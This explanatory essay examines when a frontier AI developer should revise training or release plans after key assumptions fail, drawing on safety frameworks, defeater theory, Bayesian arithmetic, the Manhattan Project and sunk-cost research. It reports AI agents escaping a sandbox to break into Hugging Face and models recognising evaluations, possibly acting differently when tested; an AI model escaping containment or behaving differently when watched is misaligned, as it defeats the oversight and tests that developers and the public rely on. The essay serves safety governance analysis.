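# Whether to keep a committed AI development or deployment plan after its premises are undermined

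## AI developers' plans and the assumptions behind them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, make large decisions long before they can see the results. They book computing capacity a year or more ahead, set release dates, and publish conditions under which they will delay. Each decision rests on assumptions about the model, the tests, the competition or the law. Some of these assumptions prove wrong while the company is still carrying out its plan, and it must then decide whether to keep or change the plan.

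In a hypothetical case, a developer is in the fifth month of a six-month training run and has spent $800 million of a $1 billion budget. It has told customers to expect the model in spring. When managers approved the run, they assumed that a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, would keep users from getting help with biological weapons. Testers can now get past the classifier in an afternoon, in several ways, and the engineers do not know whether they can fix it. The developer has also publicly promised to delay any release whose safeguards fail. One executive wants to finish the run because only a month and $200 million remain. Another points out that the company made its promise expecting competitors to make the same one, and none has. The developer has to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model, and whether its promise still binds it.

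The training run and the spring release are plans, meaning settled courses of action around which the company has arranged its other work. A plan becomes a commitment once the company has given itself or others reason to expect that it will keep the plan, so that dropping it would have drawbacks. The assumption about the classifier is a premise, one of the reasons for adopting the plan. A premise is load-bearing if the company would not have adopted the plan without it, and new evidence undermines a premise by showing it to be false or making it much less credible. The testers' result undermines the premise about the classifier, which is load-bearing for the release but may not be for the training run, since the managers might well have trained the model anyway and looked for a better safeguard before selling it. The company reconsiders a plan when it reopens the decision, even if it ends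 up keeping the plan, and revises the plan only if it changes the decision.

### What a developer commits at each stage

In pre-training, the developer has a model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives the model its general knowledge. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Many of these tasks involve running code or using software tools, so a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. Employees then start to use the model in their own work, and finally the company releases it to selected customers or to everyone.

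OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides the process into development and deployment. Development covers designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards. Deployment covers releasing the system to certain users or using it for certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a model is in deployment as soon as the developer's own staff start using it for their work.

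Most computing costs come before a model's release. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing that gives unusually detailed figures for these costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion. It estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that went on training, research and internal use, and $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

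The contracts last much longer than any one model. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI under terms that extend into 2029, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About $414 billion of that, or 80%, was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Other estimates combine firm and potential spending, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than any single total.

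Anthropic's income has no guaranteed minimum. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its liquidity, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* attributes this risk to the company's combination of fixed costs and revenue that depends on usage. A developer in this position has a strong motive to finish each model and sell it. But the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity, not to complete a particular training run. Tom's Hardware quotes the company describing its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and stating that customers want more than it can supply. Halting a run could therefore free machines to serve paying customers, at least while demand exceeds supply.

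Stopping has other drawbacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the security work accompanying OpenAI's pause that summer caused significant costs and delays to research. Staff also build their work around a model. Sales and support teams prepare for a release date, and researchers come to depend on the current model to make the next one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic includes this reliance among the risks in its prospectus.

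A developer can still give up one stage of a plan and keep another. When OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The hypothetical developer could likewise cancel its spring date without discarding five months of training.

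### Commitments to hold back

Supply contracts and release dates mostly commit developers to proceed, but developers also commit to delay or stop if stated conditions arise. These commitments usually appear in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and which safeguards it then applies. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere had neither, and six companies had both: Anthropic (which has since withdrawn its pledge to pause), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

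OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at different stages depending on a model's capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be deployed until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient are therefore also responsible for the product plans that a negative decision would disrupt.

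The usual promise in a framework is an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. In the worked example, X is the ability to give a malicious person advice good enough that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these terms should neither deploy nor store the model.

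Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when the danger will come can accept the same promise. Those who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who think it remote can expect to do little more than testing. The promise becomes burdensome only when a test result meets the condition, or trigger, and by then the developer may have a nearly finished model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, which are not themselves commitments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends the idea to training and proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier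 RL run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that anyone can easily make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even a rough safety case would help the invented developer. It would state the claim that the classifier works and show which later claims depend on it, so the managers could see at once how much of their argument the testers had undermined.

### Who can hold a developer to its word

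A company can drop a budget or an internal deadline without breaking a promise to anyone else, but a safety policy can also be a commitment to staff. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its first framework would be an "internal forcing function" that would make safeguards a requirement for training and launching models and show a growing workforce that they mattered. The company also had to expand hiring for its security and other safety teams to be ready in time, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. If management later drops such a policy, it changes the terms on which some of those people chose to work there.

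In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements, which give evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI tied them to the voluntary accord it had signed at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

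Contract partners are best able to hold a developer to its commitments, because they can sue for payment. Breaking a commitment to proceed has therefore tended to carry a clearer penalty than breaking a commitment to hold back, though the law has begun to narrow this gap. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. OpenAI (2026) responded to this law and to European rules with a separate governance document, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the legal minimum. Developers that must comply with a published framework can still rewrite it, since all twelve frameworks in METR's count contain terms for updating them.

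California has also turned to older law, suing OpenAI in November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the claim about misleading consumers rests on consumer-protection law. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. If the consumer-protection claim succeeds, a developer could be penalized for a statement about safety even where no contract or AI statute makes the statement binding.

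### Four kinds of premise

Technical premises concern whether safeguards hold. Until July 2026, OpenAI relied heavily on sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a model under test away from other systems. Its agents then escaped one and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not depend on sandboxing alone, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings. The company kept its broader plan to train such models and replaced the premise that had failed. A developer can do that only if it finds a substitute that does the same job, and the engineers in the invented case do not yet know whether they can find one.

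Much of the if-then approach depends on the evidential premise that tests can reveal what a model is able to do. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that most tests of dangerous capabilities are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge probably could not guide someone through building a weapon, but a model that passes might or might not be able to. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, though they did not establish that it was high. Laboratory trials with human participants might have resolved the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a commitment to stop at that threshold gives little guidance.

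Strategic premises concern competitors, and they can support a commitment either to hold back or to go ahead. Anthropic's hope that publishing its framework would lead others to adopt similar policies favoured holding back, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted such policies. The expectation that rivals will overtake any company that waits favours going ahead. Mowshowitz finds this expectation in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will not slow frontier development on its own and claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its models come to build their successors. Such beliefs are hard to check from outside, partly because acting on them can make them true, as when a company speeds up because it expects a race and so gives its competitors a reason to race.

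The last kind of premise is the political one that regulation will come. Anthropic expected that no single company could implement some later safeguards alone, and hoped that by the time it needed them governments would see the danger and help. This has happened only in part. California, New York and the European Union moved to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but Anthropic judged in February 2026 that safety had gained little traction at the US federal level. By November, Reuters reported, US legislators were debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. With such mixed results, a developer could call a general premise of "regulation" either fulfilled or failed, unless it had written down which law it expected and by what year.

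### Two opposite errors

A company can keep following a plan after the reasons for it no longer hold. The hypothetical developer would be doing this if it released the model in spring because it had already spent $800 million and told its customers about the release, even though the safeguard that justified the release does not work. Finishing the training is a separate decision, which could still make sense if the company can do it safely and has some use for a model it may not be able to sell.

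A company can also drop a sound commitment on the pretext that the reasons for it no longer apply. An executive who points out that competitors have said nothing about joining the company's promise to delay may have found a real flaw in it. If the company made the promise only because it expected others to join, that reason no longer holds. But the company presumably also made it because a model with a broken safeguard could help somebody kill people. This second reason holds whether or not competitors join, and would weaken only if one of them already sold a model that gave the same help.

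Developers can make this second mistake without breaking a written promise, by gradually lowering their standards as models improve. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, proposes that developers act as if they had written their conditions years ago. It gives the example of a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause if an AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, argues that models have since done this or come close, and concludes that companies should pause. A developer could reply that it has learned since 2020 which of these behaviours matter, and that people who had never seen such models would have chosen the wrong threshold. That may well be true, but a developer that simply did not want to stop would say the same, so the reply is convincing only if the developer can name what it learned and show that the lesson is relevant to the danger the condition was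 meant to guard against.

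## What it takes for evidence to undermine a plan

A developer that wants to drop a plan or promise because an assumption has failed should be able to point to the evidence. The evidence may show that the assumption is false, or only that the developer had poor grounds for believing it, in which case the assumption could still be true.

The philosopher John Pollock built this distinction into his account of defeasible reasoning, in which evidence justifies a conclusion until further information removes the justification. *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who believes a wall is grey because it looks grey, when it is a white wall in dim light. Pollock calls information that removes a justification a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. *Justification and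 Defeat* illustrates undercutting with an object that looks red under red lights. Someone who learns about the lights can no longer infer the object's colour from its appearance, but has no reason to think it is some other colour.

In the hypothetical case, the testers who get past the classifier have rebutting evidence, because they have shown that it doesn't work. Suppose instead that the testers had found no way past it, but the developer later noticed that they had attacked a stricter version than the one customers would get. Their failure to get past it would not show whether the customers' version works, though it might. The developer would need to rerun the test on that version, whereas a classifier that testers have beaten needs repair or replacement.

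Philosophers still argue about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon holds that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a belief about what the original belief rests on, while a rebutting defeater works by itself. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this. Whoever is right, a developer has a practical reason to track what its confidence rests on, because how much a faulty test should matter depends on how much of that confidence came from the test.

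Safety engineers have adopted Pollock's terms, for instance in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a strict rule for using them. A claim counts as unsupported until someone has refuted each defeater that affects it, or has accepted the defeater and dealt with it. Every claim that depends on the unsupported one also counts as unsupported, up to the claim that the whole system is safe. Under this rule, an unresolved doubt about the classifier is enough to stop the developer from relying on it. The rule is demanding because testers can probably raise doubts faster than engineers can settle them. The paper also proposes a way to decide which doubts to address first.

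### Tests that the model may have recognised

Much of the undercutting evidence in current AI testing concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses scenarios where the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. In later tests, neither of two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, spontaneously attempted sabotage. But every model AISI tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to, so AISI could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised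 the test.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had met the same difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's report on the model, as quoted by Ivanov on LessWrong.

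The number of such remarks is not a reliable measure of how often a model recognizes an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's figures for Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. A tester who counted only the remarks would have thought that evaluation awareness was falling when it was rising.

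A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, treats recognition and behaviour change as separate questions and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which one was at issue. Proof that a model recognised a test therefore weakens a good result but does not invalidate it. Testers can also try to remove the cues that reveal a test. UK AISI improved its test environment until models mostly could not distinguish ordinary tasks run inside it from real deployment data. The models could still identify alignment tests from the content of the tasks.

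Bad results are open to the same doubt. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it has detected that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. A developer can therefore dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the model knew the situation wasn't real, and may be right. But the same objection applies to any good results the developer relied on from that kind of test, which leaves it with less evidence of safety than it thought it had.

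### Finding the premises a plan depends on

Whether any of this affects a plan depends on which premises the plan needs. RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for identifying them while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) list the assumptions under an existing plan and ask whether the plan would change significantly if each one were false. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the assumptions that meet this test load-bearing. Dewar pays most attention to those that are also vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could overturn them within the period the plan covers.

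An assumption can concern something the organisation cares about a great deal without being load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces and had spent heavily to prepare for this, but its plan would stay the same if it had to fight alone. The planners also assumed, without stating it anywhere, that American long-range weapons would work well, and the plan was in serious trouble if they didn't. RAND's researchers found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. They published nine as examples, and of those they judged only the unstated ones arguably important.

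To find a plan's unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look for sentences that express a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because an army could sensibly do the opposite, so one can ask what would have to be true of the world for offense to be the better option. A promise to produce the highest quality soldiers is less useful, because no army would set out to produce bad ones. Similarly, an AI developer's premises are easier to find in "we will release the model in spring, behind a classifier" than in "we will release the model safely." The developer is assuming that its engineers can repair by spring whatever the testers find. It is also assuming that users cannot get around the classifier and that nobody steals the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the classifier.

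The planners are not always the best people to make the list. Dewar suggests showing it to an outsider and saying that it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites the outsider to add one that seemed too obvious to mention. Planners also lose sight of assumptions when a plan succeeds. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of the book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had not expected to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. A developer whose classifier has worked for three models in a row may stop considering that it could fail.

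For each load-bearing and vulnerable assumption, the planners define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is failing or dangerously weak. In Dewar's example of a dinner on a restaurant patio, a forecast of rain is a signpost. The planners also choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as reserving a table, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car. For the classifier, a signpost might be outside testers getting a dangerous answer within forty hours of work. The developer could shape the outcome by paying people to attack the classifier early, and hedge by preparing a version of the model for vetted customers only.

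Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. Evaluation awareness makes both conditions hard to meet. If a test score depends on whether the model noticed it was being tested, the score is ambiguous and may be too ambiguous to trigger a stopping rule.

There is little evidence that the method improves outcomes. Its developers acknowledged in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method, and judged theirs a success because Army planners found it useful. In one of Dewar's examples, a manufacturer's plans assumed continued economic growth. His team pointed this out in late 2000, and the market fell before the company had fully considered what it would do in a downturn.

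### How much a failed test should change the developer's mind

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its safeguards hold. It runs a test that unsound safeguards fail 80% of the time. Sound safeguards also fail it 20% of the time, perhaps because graders sometimes mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one.

Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 900 would have safeguards that hold, and 180 of those would fail the test anyway. The other 100 would have safeguards that do not hold, and 80 of those would fail. So 180 of the 260 failures, or 69%, would come from developers whose safeguards hold. The table applies the same calculation, Bayes' rule, to further independent failures.

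| Failed tests | Safeguards hold and all tests fail | Safeguards do not hold and all tests fail | Probability that they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.26 = 69% |
| 2 | 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036 | 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 0.036 / 0.1 = 36% |
| 3 | 0.036 × 0.2 = 0.0072 | 0.064 × 0.8 = 0.0512 | 0.0072 / 0.0584 = 12% |

After one failure, the probability that the developer's safeguards do not hold rises from 10% to 31%. They probably still hold, but whether that risk is high enough to justify stopping depends on how much harm a mistake would do. After two failures, the safeguards are more likely broken than sound.

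These figures depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. In the hypothetical case, the testers have several working attacks and can show the dangerous answers they obtained, which would be very unlikely if the classifier worked. With a false-alarm probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, a single failure lowers the developer's confidence from 90% to about 10%.

The table also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the safeguards hold, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of another. Tests that share a grader, a set of prompts or a software environment often are not independent. If the second test merely repeats the first, a second failure adds no evidence, and the probability that the safeguards hold stays at 69%. Suppose instead that the second test copies the first result half the time and is independent the other half. After one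 failure, the probability of a second is 0.6 if the safeguards hold (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 0.9 if they do not (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). After both failures, the probability that the safeguards hold is 0.108 / 0.18, or 60%, compared with 36% after two independent failures.

Ten passes in one test environment that the model can recognise may provide little more evidence than a single pass. A developer would therefore usually learn more from a second team using different methods than from running the same test again.

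The same arithmetic applies to undercutting evidence. Suppose the developer was at first 69% confident that its safeguards hold, and reached 90% because they passed an earlier test, a result four times as likely if they hold as if they do not. If it now learns that they would have passed either way, it should return to 69%, the same drop a failed test would have caused.

### When other reasons remain

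A plan can survive the loss of a premise if the remaining reasons are enough to justify it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example from safety cases. The paper extends an earlier Google DeepMind case that relied on inability, the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. The extended case also relies on control, meaning oversight and other safeguards that would prevent harm even from a capable model. Many of the doubts the paper lists would defeat a case based on inability alone but are less serious for one that relies on both.

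However, the second support has to hold even when the first fails. The hypothetical developer might concede that its classifier is weak but add that it also monitors accounts and bans anyone who asks about weapons. If the monitoring system uses the same classifier to flag accounts, an attack that evades the classifier also evades the monitoring.

It can be hard to tell whether a reason for a plan was there from the start or was added after the original reason failed. The best evidence is a record written before the bad news. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that engineers record, for every doubt about a safety argument, why they included or dismissed it and what they were assuming, so that reviewers can reassess that decision if circumstances change. A developer could keep the same kind of record of its reasons for a plan.

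But a reason in the original record may have been too weak to justify the plan by itself. If the developer noted at the start that the new model would help recruitment, that benefit does not become enough to justify the release when the safety argument fails. The developer should ask whether it would have approved the plan for the surviving reason alone. It should also check that the reason supports the same action, since a reason to finish training may not be a reason to release the model.

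A reason found late may still be good, since circumstances change and people learn. But a developer that relies on it is making a new decision, and should examine the reason as critically as if someone were proposing the plan for the first time.

### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project lost one of its founding premises while the work was under way. Fear of a German bomb had driven early British and American efforts, and it peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, just as they moved from research to production. By the end of that year, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never expanded their research into a large industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

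The Allies learned slowly that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere, mainly because its agents could find no sign of the industrial effort a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not treat this as final while reports of German raw material remained unexplained. His reply was somewhat reasonable, since agents can miss things. It became much harder to justify after November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit reported the findings of Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to examine German laboratories, documents and scientists. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves still seems to have had some doubt until the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists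 in spring 1945.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, was there only because of the German threat. In a passage that Miller (2005) reproduces, he wrote that he had persuaded himself the Allies needed a bomb solely to deter Hitler from using one, and that he had never envisaged using it, even against Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalls that once it was evident the Germans had abandoned their project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

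Rotblat's departure may have had other causes. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that his biographer, Andrew Brown, believes the project partly pushed him out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and James Chadwick, who led the British team, had reason to remove its non-British members. Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality, and his family was trapped in Poland. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat himself warned that he had left out personal elements and that this did not make them unimportant.

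The timing fits Rotblat's own account fairly well. In March 1944 he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, and he stayed another nine months. In a 1998 interview, quoted by a commenter under Wellerstein's post, he explained that he had doubted the German threat from his first weeks at Los Alamos but couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. According to another quotation there, Chadwick passed on an intelligence report that the Germans weren't working on a bomb, and a few days later Rotblat told him he wanted to leave. Brown's explanation and Rotblat's could both be true, since Chadwick may have been glad to grant a request that Rotblat had his own reasons to make.

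Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, including many whose main motive had been Germany. They most often told him that they stayed out of scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others argued that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. On one reading, these scientists had lost their original reason for building the bomb and found new ones because they were already working on it.

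The physicist Robert Wilson gives some support to this reading in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982. In early 1945 he called a meeting at Los Alamos to ask why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. About twenty people came. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, dominated the discussion and pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. Those present agreed on what Wilson called a "rationalization": the world should know about the bomb before it arranged the peace, so they should build and demonstrate it.

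On the other reading, the project never depended on Germany alone. The United States had been at war with Japan since 1941, and in June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, was already discussing with President Roosevelt the possible use of the bomb against Japan. Groves's remark about the Soviets also predates the Alsos findings. If the men in charge had these purposes all along, the end of the German threat removed a premise that Rotblat and some of his colleagues depended on but the government no longer needed.

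The second reading seems right about the government, at least by 1944, and the first about many of the scientists. Officials had considered Japan as a reason for the programme before the German threat disappeared, and it could have been sufficient on its own. But it changed the plan. Bush had told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind, and a weapon meant to deter a German bomb had become one to use against a country that had no bomb. The argument about the United Nations is a weaker reason for what followed. It arose after the original premise had failed, and it supported a demonstration, whereas the United States dropped the bombs on two cities in August 1945.

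## Sunk costs and the reasons to finish

One executive at the hypothetical developer wants to finish the training run because it needs only another month and $200 million. This is sensible to consider, since the company would get a finished model for $200 million. It is easy to confuse with a bad reason, that stopping would waste the $800 million already spent. That money is a sunk cost, meaning that no present choice can recover it. The company is $800 million poorer whether it finishes or stops, so the amount is not a reason to do either.

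Economists' usual rule, as Heath (1995) gives it, is to choose the action whose future benefits most exceed its future costs. A developer that follows this rule compares the benefits of finishing, minus the remaining costs, with the net benefits of its best alternative.

### When finishing a run is worthwhile

Suppose the developer had discovered the weakness in its classifier a little earlier, after spending $700 million of the $1 billion. It expects to earn $2 billion from releasing the model if the safeguards hold, and to lose $500 million if they fail. Abandoning the run brings in nothing and costs nothing more. If p is the probability that the safeguards hold, then in millions of dollars:

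- Starting the run was worthwhile if 2,000p − 500(1 − p) − 1,000 > 0, or p > 60%.
- Finishing it is worthwhile if 2,000p − 500(1 − p) − 300 > 0, or p > 32%.

A company can therefore be right to finish a run that it would have been wrong to start. At 50%, the developer expects to lose $250 million on the whole project if it finishes, but it loses the full $700 million if it stops, so it expects to be $450 million better off by finishing. A manager who cancels because the run will never pay back its cost makes the same mistake as one who continues in order to recover the money, because both let the $700 million already spent affect the choice.

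These figures count only the developer's own gains and losses. Suppose a failure costs $3 billion, of which $500 million falls on the developer and the rest on people harmed by the model's misuse. With the full $3 billion counted, finishing is worthwhile only if 2,000p − 3,000(1 − p) − 300 > 0, or p > 66%. The table applies both calculations to the earlier case of a developer that starts out 90% confident and then sees its safeguards fail independent tests.

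| Failed tests | Probability that safeguards hold | Developer's expected gain from finishing ($ million) | Expected gain counting harm to others ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1,450 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 69% | 925 | 150 |
| 2 | 36% | 100 | −1,500 |
| 3 | 12% | −500 | −2,700 |

After two failed tests, the developer expects to gain $100 million by finishing, while society expects to lose $1.5 billion. The result would be the same if the managers ignored the $700 million, as economists recommend, because most of the harm does not appear in the company's accounts. If customers gained another $1 billion beyond what they paid, the threshold would fall from 66% to 55%, but society would still expect to lose $1.1 billion from finishing at 36%.

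The example treats finishing and releasing the model as one decision. If a developer could finish the model without releasing it, or pause to learn more, it might do better than with either option in the example.

### Evidence that people honour sunk costs

Philosophers call letting a sunk cost influence a decision "honouring" it. The best-known evidence that people do this comes from Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They randomly charged the first 60 people who bought season tickets at the Ohio University Theater the normal $15, $2 less or $7 less. They excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for the small discount and 3.29 for the large one. Because the prices were assigned at random, the groups should have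 been equally keen to see the plays.

The result is weaker than its reputation. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The $7 discount reduced attendance hardly more than the $2 discount did, though it made the sunk cost much smaller. The differences that were significant were so only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted.

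Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect in a questionnaire about an aircraft. Students imagined running a company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the funds. Only 10 of 60 other students agreed to spend $1 million to start developing such a plane in competition with the same rival.

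The choices were not quite equivalent, because students who finished the old project would get a $10 million plane for their last $1 million, while those who started afresh would get a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer tried to correct this by asking another group about spending $10 million on a new plane, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But this group would have had to spend $10 million, while those finishing the old project had to spend only another $1 million. Still, a plane that is worse than its rival may not be worth even the last $1 million, so sunk cost probably explains most of the gap.

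In a follow-up, students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already invested gave 41% on average, and those who had not gave 34%. The forward-looking rule doesn't protect against this bias, because it also depends on an estimate of the chance of success. If the developer's unbiased estimate were 28%, a seven-point bias would raise it to 35%, above the 32% needed to justify finishing.

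Most later studies also found the effect. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from research between 1976 and 2013. On average, higher sunk costs moved people towards the option they had already invested in by 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63), a moderate effect. The average was 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into a project and 0.58 for decisions about using something already bought, such as a theatre ticket. The difference between these averages was not statistically significant, but results varied between studies much more than chance would explain.

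Roth and colleagues also found that familiarity with economics made no significant difference to the sunk-cost effect. In project decisions, the effect was stronger when a long time had passed between investments, so a developer's attachment to a training run may not fade over the months.

Most of these studies asked people about imaginary situations, and tests with real choices have given less consistent results. In a large field experiment in Zambia, the price households paid for a water purifier did not affect how much they used it. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk cost bias when participants chose whether to continue an investment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the effect "empirically elusive" and suggest that assigning discounts, as in the theatre study, may not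 be a good way to produce it.

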